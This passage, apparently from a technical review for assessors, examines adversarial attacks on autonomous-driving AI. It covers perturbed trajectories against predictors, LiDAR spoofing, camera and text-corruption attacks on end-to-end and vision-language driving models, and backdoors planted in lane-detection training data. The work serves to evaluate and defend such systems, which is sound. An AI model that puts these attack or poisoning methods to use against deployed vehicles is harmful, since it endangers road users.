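In another case, the attack hid a real lane change. The forecasts showed the other car going straight as it moved into the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle recognised the manoeuvre 2.5 seconds late. The defences did not help because the attacking path was smooth for most of that time. Missing a real lane change can be more dangerous than predicting a false one, since the ego vehicle has less time to avoid a real collision. Each type of error needs its own test, one in which the other car stays in its lane and one in which it cuts in.

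### Whether a car could drive the path

Zhang's limits depended on acceleration calculated from widely spaced positions. Moving one recorded position sideways by *d* metres, without moving the positions before and after it, changes the calculated acceleration by 2*d*/Δ*t*², where Δ*t* is the time between positions. With two positions a second, as in nuScenes and Apolloscape, a 1-metre shift adds only 8 m/s², which looks just about possible. But a car driving straight before and after the swerve would need about 16 m/s² to move out and back in the one second between the neighbouring positions, which is more than tyre grip allows. With ten positions a second, the same shift adds 200 m/s², which is clearly impossible.

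Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, addressed this by first reconstructing a finely sampled path and then changing the driver's inputs instead of the positions. They used the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. At each short step, speed *v*, heading *θ* and position (*x*, *y*) follow from acceleration *a* and path curvature *κ*:

*v*′ = *v* + *a*Δ*t*, *θ*′ = *θ* + *vκ*Δ*t*, *x*′ = *x* + *v* cos *θ* Δ*t*, *y*′ = *y* + *v* sin *θ* Δ*t*.

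The attack searches for values of *a* and *κ* within a real car's limits. Cao's team noted that the highest acceleration calculated from nuScenes exceeded 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach, so the dataset's statistics were a poor guide to those limits. They compared the methods on AgentFormer, a 2021 predictor, with map input.

| Attack | ADE | Paths that broke the curvature limit |
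|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | – |
| Zhang's method | 2.34 m | 10% |
| Zhang's method with corrected limits | 1.88 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, with the latest position and motion fixed | 2.23 m | 0% |
| AdvDO | 3.39 m | 0% |

Correcting the limits almost eliminated the effect of Zhang's method, but AdvDO found much more damaging paths within the same kind of limits. Zhang's method shrank the whole change whenever one part broke a limit, which probably explains some of the difference. A weak attack can make a model look robust, so an assessor needs both realistic limits and a search that works well within them.

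The team then connected the predictor to two planners and simulated 150 scenes. When the ego vehicle replanned every half second, a rule-based planner had 12 collisions, and a more flexible planner had 7 collisions and left the road 23 times. When the ego vehicle followed a six-second plan without updating it, the rule-based planner's collisions rose to 26, and the flexible planner had 10 collisions and left the road 43 times. These totals are not estimates of crash risk, because the other cars replayed recorded paths and couldn't react, and the study gives no counts for the same scenes without an attack.

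Both methods changed only the neighbour's past path and compared the forecast with its original future path. This can exaggerate the error. If a swerve leaves a driver unable to make a planned left turn, a forecast that the car will go straight may be correct. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) therefore required the attacker's future path to stay drivable and close to the original manoeuvre.

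The attacks targeted Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. Forecasts covered only 1.2 seconds, and the average displacement error (ADE) without an attack was 0.115 metres. Changing positions without vehicle limits raised ADE to 4.045 metres, but the two older position-based methods needed average accelerations above 30 m/s² and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres. Changing acceleration and curvature instead raised ADE to 1.030 metres, or 0.250 metres when the future path was also limited.

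The 0.250-metre figure probably understates the threat. Under the same limits, an attack aimed at FDE instead of ADE produced an ADE of 0.581 metres, so the search behind the lower figure had missed a stronger path. Even so, realistic limits removed most of the error reported for the older methods in this test.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests confirm that small, drivable changes can mislead a predictor, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied the 2025 attack to Trajectron++ and ADAPT, a 2023 model. They used the simulator's left turns and recordings from German roundabouts. The table gives the ADE in metres.

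| Model and traffic | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 m | Changes up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

On roundabouts, Trajectron++ was far more accurate than ADAPT in normal traffic but far less accurate under attack. Attacks barely changed ADAPT's error on roundabouts but more than doubled it on left turns. Neither a model's age nor its accuracy in normal traffic predicts its robustness, and a result from one type of junction may not apply to another.

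In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a search that needs even less feedback than Zhang's black-box method. The only feedback it uses is whether a path causes a large enough error. The search starts with a path that does, then moves it closer to the original while checking that the error is still large enough. They counted an attack as successful if the path satisfied a vehicle-dynamics model and the average deviation exceeded 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the road. Success rates were 76–81% for GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, and 41% for Trajectron++ with one.

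Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries. Someone driving beside a robotaxi can't query its predictor 1,000 times, and can infer its forecasts only roughly from the car's braking. The attacker would need a copy of the model or a surrogate, so needing little feedback doesn't by itself make the attack practical on a road.

These studies support the older finding in general, but the original percentages should be treated as specific to their models, data and limits. Trajectron++ dates from 2020 and GRIP++ from 2019, so the results provide little evidence about the private predictors in robotaxis in late 2026. The Audi experiment by Mohan and colleagues doesn't supply that evidence, because no hostile driver produced the altered inputs. An assessor of a current system needs new tests on the supplier's own predictor.

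### Attacks through the map and the LiDAR

Predictors that use a map can also inherit its errors. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) lists changes to the map among the ways to test a predictor, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites an attack that corrupts the map a predictor needs. The driver of a neighbouring car can't normally change the map. An attacker would need access to the stored map or its supply chain, or to the road markings if the autonomous car builds its map from camera images as it drives.

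Testers can measure this weakness without an attack algorithm. They can replay the same recorded traffic with an altered map, in which a lane is bent or deleted or a junction is moved by a few metres, and count how many forecasts leave the real road or enter the ego vehicle's lane. Roadworks can also make the map differ from the road, so the test is worth running even if nobody is likely to tamper with the map.

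In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked the predictor by causing errors in perception. They put ordinary objects such as pieces of cardboard around a parked car, which made the LiDAR detector misjudge the car's position and heading. The tracker turned these errors into apparent movement, and the predictor forecast that the parked car would pull out in front of the ego vehicle.

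The latest tracked state mattered most. Changing it alone cut the average distance between Trajectron++'s forecast for the parked car and the ego vehicle's planned path from 6.3 metres to 2.7 metres. For AgentFormer the distance fell to 3.9 metres, whereas changing any one of the four earlier states left it at 5.0 metres or more. This is consistent with AdvDO, where keeping the latest state unchanged made the attack much weaker. The attacker can therefore concentrate on one point along the ego vehicle's approach and worry less about the vehicle's exact speed.

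On 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack caused a collision rate of up to 63%. Since the parked car never moves, this rate probably counts forecasts that crossed the planned path, not physical crashes. The planner responded by braking, accelerating or changing lanes suddenly. The team also demonstrated the attack on a real test car at several speeds.

The attacker needs white-box knowledge of the detector, tracker and predictor but doesn't have to drive, which removes one of the main practical difficulties. The attacked system relied on LiDAR for perception. Radar might show that the parked car was stationary, so testers should repeat the scene with all of the ego vehicle's sensors running. They should also log the parked car's tracked speed and heading to find out whether the error began in perception or prediction.

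### What the defences cost

Attack paths often change acceleration frequently, and Zhang and colleagues based their defences on this. Smoothing replaces each position with the average of that position and the ones just before and after it. Data augmentation adds random changes, within physical limits, to half of the training paths so that the model learns to forecast from uneven driving. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the defence and planned around it.

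Adversarial training generates attacks against the model during training and teaches it to forecast correctly despite them. Ordinary adversarial training works poorly for trajectory prediction because many predictors choose among possible futures at random, which hides the direction the attack should take. The attacks also change as the model learns, and the model may start to ignore the neighbour's history. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called RobustTraj in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. It removes the randomness while generating attacks, trains on normal paths at the same time, and adds realistic paths from a vehicle model.

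Randomised smoothing runs the predictor on several copies of the neighbour's path (20 in the 2026 tests), each with random noise added, and averages the forecasts. This should weaken attacks that depend on precise positions, and the predictor doesn't need retraining.

| Defence | Model and study | Error under attack | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | Three models, Zhang and colleagues | −26% | +11% |
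| Smoothing every path in use | Three models, Zhang and colleagues | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths | Three models, Zhang and colleagues | −12% | +6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | AgentFormer, Cao, Xu and colleagues | −25% | +35% |
| RobustTraj | AgentFormer, Cao, Xu and colleagues | −46% | +3% |
| Randomised smoothing | Trajectron++ on roundabouts, Schumann and colleagues (2026) | −72% | +194% |
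| Randomised smoothing | ADAPT on roundabouts, Schumann and colleagues (2026) | −17% | −8% |

The rows come from different attacks and datasets, so they can't be ranked against each other. The AgentFormer figures are for changes of up to 0.5 metres and the randomised-smoothing figures for changes of up to 0.25 metres.

RobustTraj has the best balance between robustness to attacks and accuracy on normal data. In tests with a planner, attacks caused 10 collisions with the ordinary model and none with the robust one. The attacks could change positions without obeying vehicle dynamics, so the test was harsher than a real driver could make it. That is a reasonable way to test a defence, but the 46% improvement may not carry over to attacks that a car could physically carry out. Average displacement error (ADE) may also understate the loss of accuracy on normal data. In *AdvDO*, 35.1% of normal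 forecasts ended too far from the true position after adversarial training, up from 28.2%.

The 2026 study concludes that randomised smoothing reduces normal accuracy little or not at all. Its results for Trajectron++ on roundabouts contradict this, since the normal ADE almost tripled, from 0.116 to 0.341 metres. The study also doesn't describe attacks designed to defeat the averaging, so an assessor should run some before relying on smoothing.

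Map input makes forecasts more accurate overall, but doesn't reliably reduce the error an attack adds. On nuScenes, it lowered Trajectron++'s normal ADE from 5.31 to 2.69 metres and its ADE under Zhang's attack from 8.73 to 6.81. The attack therefore added 3.4 metres without the map and 4.1 metres with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the model with a map as less sensitive, citing reductions of 22% in normal ADE and 31% in ADE under attack, but those figures match the reductions in ADE and FDE under attack in their results table. *DTP-Attack* provides better evidence for maps, since using one roughly halved the attack's success rate. However, a map can't show whether a particular driver is about to change lanes, even where it shows that a lane change is unlikely.

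### When almost every alarm is false

Smoothing only suspicious paths requires a detector to identify them. Zhang's best detector, which flagged paths whose acceleration varied too much, caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths.

Suppose one path in a million is an attack. Among a million paths, the detector is expected to raise 0.88 correct alarms and about 270,000 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is

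0.88 × 0.000001 / (0.88 × 0.000001 + 0.27 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0000033,

or about one in 307,000. If the ego vehicle checks ten neighbours every three seconds, it will raise about 54 false alarms a minute.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 27% to about 0.00009%. If the results were independent, ten alarms in a row from the same neighbour would occur for 28% of attackers and about two in a million normal drivers, so waiting for ten would raise the share of genuine alarms to about 12%. But the attack would have to last 30 seconds, and an erratic driver is likely to trigger the detector repeatedly, so the real figure would be much lower.

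Whether the detector is usable depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Slightly smoothing a path does little harm, and the 6% rise in normal error already includes the effect of false alarms. Braking or pulling over at every alarm would be intolerable, and would give an attacker an easier way to stop the car. The one-in-a-million attack rate is only an illustration, but the conclusion changes little if attacks are a hundred times more common.

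### Attack or rare safety test

Driving one of these paths on a real road would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer the attacking car, while Lou and colleagues argue that following a precomputed path precisely is hard and that many such paths assume a particular speed for the ego vehicle. An attack that relies on shifts of 0.2 metres needs steering errors smaller than that. For the attack to work, the ego vehicle must also measure the shifts accurately, and its tracker may smooth some of them away. Tests of the motion-only attacks described here fed the altered path to a predictor or ran in a simulator, so they don't show how many attacks would still work despite these errors on the road.

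Testers can estimate this by adding errors to the planned path. They can shift it by random amounts of 0.1 to 0.3 metres, delay it by a few tenths of a second, vary the ego vehicle's speed, and pass the result through the real tracker. If the false lane change disappears after a shift of 0.1 metres, a human driver is unlikely to cause it deliberately. If it persists through all of these changes, a range of ordinary driving can trigger it, and someone will probably cause it by accident.

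For this reason, most of these cases are more useful as tests of safety in rare situations than as predictions of what attackers will do. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a way to find the worst realistic cases, and note that some normal paths have the same uneven acceleration. A distracted driver who drifts towards the lane line and corrects could produce much the same forecast.

Intent still matters when estimating how often a case will occur. A safety analyst might accept a needless hard brake that ordinary traffic would cause once in ten million kilometres. But a hostile driver who discovers a manoeuvre that causes the braking can repeat it every day, against any car running the same software. Testers should therefore record how easily a person can reproduce each failure, starting with simple feints that need no optimisation, and shouldn't dismiss an easily repeated failure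 because it is rare in ordinary traffic.

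## Judging the harm from a wrong plan

A slightly wrong forecast may cause a crash even though a badly wrong one may leave the ego vehicle's path unchanged. Suppose another car is alongside the ego vehicle in the lane to its left, travelling at the same speed. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the lane centres are 3.5 metres apart.

| What the neighbour really does | What the predictor forecasts | Error after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | ADE | Effect on the ego vehicle |
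|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | Speeds up in its own lane | 2, 4 and 6 m | 4.0 m | None |
| Keeps its lane and speed | Drifts into the ego vehicle's lane | 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 m | 1.5 m | Brakes needlessly |
| Drifts into the ego vehicle's lane | Keeps its lane and speed | 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 m | 1.5 m | Brakes too late |

The forecast with the largest ADE is the only harmless one. In the second row, the predicted centres of the two cars are 1 metre apart after three seconds, so the planner has to account for a collision. The third row has the same errors, but there the collision is real and the planner doesn't account for it.

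The first forecast is harmless only because the ego vehicle is staying in its lane. If the ego vehicle were about to move left behind the neighbour, the planner would treat 6 metres of road as free while the neighbour still occupied them.

### Measuring the effect on the plan

A planning-aware error measures how much a mistake matters to the ego vehicle's plan. The most direct way to calculate one is to run the planner twice, once with the forecast *ŝ* and once with the road users' true future *s*, and compare the results:

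*E* = *J*(plan(*ŝ*), *s*) − *J*(plan(*s*), *s*).

Here *J* is the cost of following a plan, given what the road users actually did. It can include collisions, hard braking and lost progress. *E* is zero in the first row of the table and positive in the other two.

An older metric for detectors, Planning KL Divergence, also compares two plans from the same learned planner, one based on the detector's output and one on the true positions. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that the planner may be what causes a poor score. That is a good reason not to use the metric to rank published predictors, but someone assessing a particular car needs to know how errors affect that car's planner.

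Ivanovic and Pavone's alternative needs no planner. They learn a cost function from recordings of human driving, and calculate how strongly that cost responds to a small change in each road user's forecast. This sensitivity sets a weight *w* for each of the *n* road users:

PI-ADE = (*w*₁ADE₁ + … + *w*ₙADEₙ) / *n*.

They tested it on a simulated head-on encounter, using two forecasts with identical ADE and FDE. In the first, the oncoming vehicle veered into the ego vehicle's path, and in the second, it steered away. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the first forecast, 0.21 for the second, and 0.57 for the true path. Each forecast's weight was 1 plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeded the true path's, so the first got 1.33 and the second got 1. The first error therefore counts a third more, though the paper puts the difference at 25%.

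Under this weighting, a forecast that wrongly predicts an oncoming car will steer away gets no extra weight, even though it makes a planner underestimate a real hazard. An assessor who uses PI-ADE should therefore count missed hazards separately.

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues measured the effect of their attack with both ADE and PI-ADE. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack raised ADE by 85% but PI-ADE by only 49%, which suggests that much of the added error fell where the plan was less sensitive to it.

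### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, measures how urgent a situation is. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has a TTC of 4 seconds. If the car behind is no faster, the gap isn't closing and TTC has no finite value. Benchmarks use a more general version that also covers crossing paths. *RiskStage* (2026), for example, extends each vehicle's current motion a short way ahead and checks for overlaps.

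Time to collision (TTC) doesn't account for future braking. It also doesn't detect tailgating, because two cars 5 metres apart have no finite TTC if both are travelling at 30 m/s. Testers should therefore record the gap between cars as well as TTC.

### Braking for something that isn't there

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry, straight, level road. The gap between them is two seconds, or 60 metres. The ego vehicle detects an obstacle that doesn't exist and brakes at a constant rate *b* until it stops. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at a constant 7 m/s² and doesn't swerve.

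That driver needs 30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) = 109.3 metres to stop, and has 60 + 30² / (2*b*) metres available if the ego vehicle brakes at *b* m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the driver has 135 metres and stops about 26 metres behind it. At 9 m/s², the driver has only 110 metres and stops 0.7 metres behind it.

In the 9 m/s² case, the time to collision (TTC) is a seemingly comfortable 3.7 seconds when the driver behind starts to brake, but nearly all of the gap disappears because the ego vehicle is still slowing down.

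Small changes in the assumptions turn a near miss into a crash.

| Driver behind | Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | Ego vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Two-second gap, reacts in 1.5 s | Stops 26 m short | Stops 0.7 m short |
| Two-second gap, reacts in 2 s | Stops 11 m short | Crashes |
| One-second gap, reacts in 1.5 s | Crashes, closing at about 6 m/s | Crashes |

A loaded lorry that could brake at only 5 m/s² would use up the entire two-second gap even in the milder case. If a planner called for 12 m/s², as in the false lane change described earlier, the vehicle would brake as hard as its tyres allowed.

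How long the error lasts matters as much as how hard the car brakes. If the false obstacle disappears after half a second of braking at 9 m/s², the ego vehicle has slowed by 4.5 m/s. Even if it then held that lower speed, the car behind would take about 13 seconds to close the gap. A brief false detection is mostly a nuisance at this distance, so an attacker who wants a crash has to sustain the false detection. At Level 2, a supervising driver could override the braking, but if that took 1.5 seconds, the car would already have slowed by 13.5 m/s.

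Simulations can overstate or understate this risk. In one of the collisions in *AdvDO*, a false forecast made the ego vehicle stop, and a car on a replayed path hit it from behind because it couldn't brake. A simulation with no car behind the ego vehicle understates the risk, because needless braking then appears harmless.

### Camera attacks on end-to-end models

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, tested two end-to-end research models in the CARLA simulator, Transfuser and Interfuser, which both combine cameras with LiDAR. They simulated three attacks on the camera images and left the other sensors alone:

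- blur, as if sound waves had disturbed the camera's image stabiliser
- coloured strips, as if electromagnetic interference had reached the camera's circuits
- faint pixel changes designed to make a detector report objects that aren't there

The attacker couldn't inspect or query either model. Each attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh, at 20 frames a second.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits three vehicles scores 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6.

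| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck about two-thirds of the way along the route. Its score fell by more than 99%. The score multiplies penalties together, so this drop doesn't mean the attack made driving a hundred times more dangerous.

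Two runs can also get nearly identical scores but fail in very different ways. Under the strongest interference on every frame, Transfuser scored 0.26. It had no collisions or traffic violations, but got stuck after about 3 metres. That run would have blocked a lane, while the other would have injured people, so an assessor needs the list of violations as well as the score.

All the results come from one 1,130-metre route, apparently with a single run for each setting. The simulator is partly random, and some results are hard to explain as effects of an attack. For example, Interfuser scored 74.2 without an attack but 100 in three of its nine runs with interference. The large drops under continuous blur are convincing, but the smaller differences could be due to chance.

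Interfuser generally withstood attacks better, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop needlessly, and without any attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

The team also built a detector for these attacks. It checks whether images from three cameras with overlapping views are consistent with each other, and whether each frame is consistent with the one before, since an attack tends to disturb both. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor.

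The test conditions favoured the detector. It had trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, though on a different route, and nobody tried to evade it. It raised no false alarms, but only 1,780 of the samples were normal driving, so the true rate could still be up to 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. The detector therefore needs a far longer test on normal driving before it is used to trigger a stop.

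### When the model chooses from a list of paths

The models in *Off the Rails* start from a fixed set of candidate paths, more than 16,000 in one case. A learned component scores each candidate against the camera images, and the model outputs the highest-scoring one. If a safe path and an unsafe one have similar scores, a small change to the image can reverse their order, making the plan jump to a different path instead of drifting slightly.

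The attacker had white-box access and optimised one patch per model for use in all scenes. Software simulated a printed patch by pasting it onto images of nearby vehicles, scaled to cover half of each vehicle's bounding box. The table gives the share of NAVSIM scenarios in which TTC fell below the safe threshold.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
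| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%. The random patch accounts for only about 2 of the 18 percentage points added to the model's unsafe time-to-collision (TTC) rate, so most of that increase came from optimising the patch. The other three models were affected much less, so DiffusionDrive's results alone would exaggerate the threat to this kind of planner.

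Those four models had collision rates of 26–51% when the attacker could alter the camera's pixels directly and separately for each frame, although no pixel changed by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. GTRS-Aug had a 45% collision rate even though it uses learned scores for collision risk and time to collision. These scores come from the same image features that the attack corrupts, so they don't provide an independent check. *Off the Rails* recommends an explicit safety filter between the scoring and the car's controls.

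### Vision-language driving models

Some newer end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, also take text as input and write out their reasoning before they produce a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two from NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, by corrupting the text but not the camera images. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and added wrong characters, much as a poor speech-to-text system might.

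In closed-loop simulation, researchers applied one random text corruption each time they ran the model, without searching for a harmful one. The car strayed significantly further from the reference path than it did with clean text in 72% of 50 clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. For Alpamayo 1, that is about 36 clips, but successful attacks added only about three or four collisions. Treating the 72% as a crash rate would therefore overstate the number of added crashes about tenfold.

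Malicious instructions in clean text had almost no effect because the models mostly ignored them. Garbled text with no malicious instruction did more damage, so a team that tests only malicious instructions would miss the problem.

The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to its driving. In a separate test on recorded data, corruptions often changed the reasoning without changing the path much, and sometimes did the reverse. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence of a safe plan. Corruption could also make the reasoning at least twice as long, which delays the output. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 metres during each extra tenth of a second.

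Someone at the roadside can't normally edit this text. An attacker would need access to the voice interface, the navigation commands or the software between them and the model. A simple program that corrected spelling and formatting cut attackers' success rate at changing Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 84% to 43%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to this correction.

Attacks through the camera can affect these models too. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that image changes too subtle to notice degraded both vision-language-action models and more modular end-to-end ones, including in the CARLA simulator. They describe the attacker as knowing only that the target contains a Transformer, a common type of neural network. But their method creates the changes using gradients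 from the target's own image-processing network, which an outsider wouldn't have. Their description of the attacker holds only when the attacker builds the images on one model and uses them against another.

Some tests of vision-language models don't involve driving. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to attack models that answer questions about six camera views, including one model that entrants couldn't inspect. An attack that causes a wrong answer about a traffic light succeeds against that component, but only a closed-loop test can show whether a car would run the light.

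### Why these results look worse than those for modular systems

Published stop-sign attacks caused no violations in a modular system until researchers redesigned the attacks, whereas end-to-end models failed badly in several of these tests. The tests differ in too many other ways to establish that end-to-end designs are more fragile.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the model | Does the car's driving change what it senses next? |
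|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | Camera images, up to every frame | None | Yes |
| *Off the Rails*, patch | Part of each nearby vehicle's appearance | Full | No |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, closed loop | The text input | None | Yes |

The stop-sign attackers controlled one printed sign. An attacker who can alter every camera image has far more power, even without any knowledge of the model. *Off the Rails* tested two attacks on DiffusionDrive, both with full knowledge of the model. The collision rate was 13.6% with a patch and 38.4% when the attacker changed the pixels directly.

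Simulated images add another uncertainty. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) ran two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, through realistic generated images of 500 recorded traffic scenes. In each scene, they replaced one vehicle's path with a plausible one chosen to make it collide with the ego vehicle. UniAD's driving score fell from 0.683 to 0.356, and VAD's fell from 0.615 to 0.340.

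The team attributes the failures to the hostile traffic, not to image quality. But UniAD's 3D object detection score was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on the generated ones, so its perception was already much worse than it would have been on a road. The comparison with ordinary traffic is still useful because both versions used generated images, but the absolute scores probably are not. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable.

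*RiskStage* found a similar pattern without closed-loop driving. UniAD and VAD planned paths that would end in a collision in about 20% of adversarial scenes, compared with about 2% of the original scenes.

The remaining difference, the loss of intermediate checks, does concern the design. A modular car's tracker and map can correct some errors before they reach the planner, but the planners in *Off the Rails* have no check after the model chooses a path. A production car may add one, as Waymo and Zoox do, so results for a research model alone don't transfer directly to a complete vehicle.

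The evidence therefore indicates only that end-to-end research models without an independent check can fail badly when an attacker controls their inputs. It doesn't show that a modular system would do better under the same attack. To find out, a tester would have to give both designs the same sensors, routes and attacker, and run each with and without a final trajectory check.

### When stopping is the safe choice

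Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt when a car detects an attack or can't trust its sensors, but whether stopping is safe depends on what else is on the road.

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected obstacle is real, *M* the harm from hitting it and *S* the harm from stopping for nothing. If stopping would prevent the collision, it is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which means

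*p* > *S* / (*M* + *S*).

On a quiet street at 30 km/h, a needless stop might do a hundredth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, so the car should stop even if the obstacle has only a 1% chance of being real. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a needless emergency stop might do a quarter of the harm of hitting the obstacle, so the car should stop only if that chance is at least 20%. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why one confidence threshold can't suit both roads.

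The planner can also brake gently while it gathers more evidence, but this uses up distance it needs if the obstacle is real. From 30 m/s, immediate braking at 9 m/s² stops the car in 50 metres. Braking at 3 m/s² for the first half second, then at 9 m/s², extends that to about 60 metres. Braking gently first is therefore reasonable for a doubtful object 100 metres ahead, but would cause a collision with a real one at 55 metres.

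Stopping is a sound fallback when the car is already moving slowly, the road behind is clear, or the car can reach a shoulder or parking space. It is dangerous in a fast lane, just beyond a blind bend, in a junction or on a level crossing. To pull over, the car must detect the edge of the road and the traffic around it. If an attack has disabled the cameras and the other sensors cannot do this, the car may have to stop in its lane. For a few seconds, slowing down and leaving a larger gap may be safer than stopping, if the remaining sensors still detect what is ahead.

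The attacker may also want the car to stop, as people who box in robotaxis do, and a passenger being harassed may be safer if the car keeps moving.

A closed-loop test of the fallback should therefore include a following vehicle that reacts like a human driver, with several following distances and reaction times. Testers should record the ego vehicle's peak deceleration, where it stops, how long it stays there, and whether it can move off again without help. They should also repeat the attack after the ego vehicle has stopped, because a fallback that works once may leave it stuck if the attacker stays nearby.

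## Testing for poisoned training data and backdoors

A model can pass every test described so far and still contain a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never include it in a test input. An assessor therefore has to examine the training data as well as the model.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples. If *ρ* is the poisoning rate, training reduces

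(1 − *ρ*) × (average error on honest examples) + *ρ* × (average error on poisoned examples).

Each poisoned example pairs the trigger with the output the attacker wants. If no clean example contains the trigger, none contradicts this pairing, so the model can reduce its training loss on both poisoned and clean examples by giving the attacker's output when the trigger is present and behaving normally otherwise.

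Triggers work less well when they are also common in clean data. Suppose an attacker takes 1,600 examples with a car in a certain position and pairs them with a forecast that ends 12 metres short, while another 3,200 clean examples also have a car in that position. If the model can't distinguish the two groups and training penalises squared error, it will learn to predict their average. Its forecasts will then end 4 metres short in both groups, which weakens the attack and reduces accuracy on clean data.

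Standard accuracy tests miss rare triggers. If a trigger turns up by chance in 4 of 39,000 test examples and adds 3 metres of error each time, the average displacement error (ADE) rises by only 0.3 millimetres. A test set split off from the poisoned data can be misleading, because some of its answers are also false and a backdoored model may match them better than a clean one. The test data should therefore come from a separate source. Even then, good scores are weak evidence that a model is clean. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a backdoored driving model that takes images and text beat the clean version on most standard measures.

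### Traffic cones that bend a lane

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) built the first backdoor for lane detection. Their trigger was two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement that looks harmless on a road but rarely occurs by chance. They added the cones to at most 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public dataset (under 3%) and redrew the lane lines in those images to lead the wrong way. They assumed the attacker worked for a data vendor or labelling firm and didn't know what kind of lane model the developer would train.

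Because a lane model outputs points along a line rather than a label, Han and colleagues measured error as the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane. On ordinary images, four backdoored models averaged 0.5 to 2.7 degrees, about the same as clean models. With the cones in view, they averaged 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, compared with at most 3.1 for clean models.

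The researchers report that the attack succeeds about 96% of the time, but they argue that the angle is more informative, since two attacks with the same success rate can turn a car by very different amounts. They appear to have measured the angle in the camera image, so it doesn't convert directly into metres on the road.

Twenty poisoned images, or 0.55% of the training set, had nearly the same effect as 100 on three of the four models. The labelling contractor in the earlier threat statement could alter 1% of the labels, which would be enough for this attack if the images already contained the trigger.

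A second version of the attack gets past label inspection. Developers usually shrink images before training. The attacker makes faint changes to a correctly labelled image so that the shrunken copy shows a different road, with the cones in it. A reviewer who opens the full-size image sees nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore look at images after resizing, as the model receives them.

Han and colleagues also tested the backdoor on two real vehicles. One, a small unmanned vehicle, misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and hit the trees beside the road.

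Later triggers are harder to notice and more reliable. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses shapeless marks that resemble mud and still work as the viewpoint, weather and light change. It reports an average gain in attack success of 25.15% over earlier methods. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to blend triggers into the road scene, and reports a further average gain of 10.87%.

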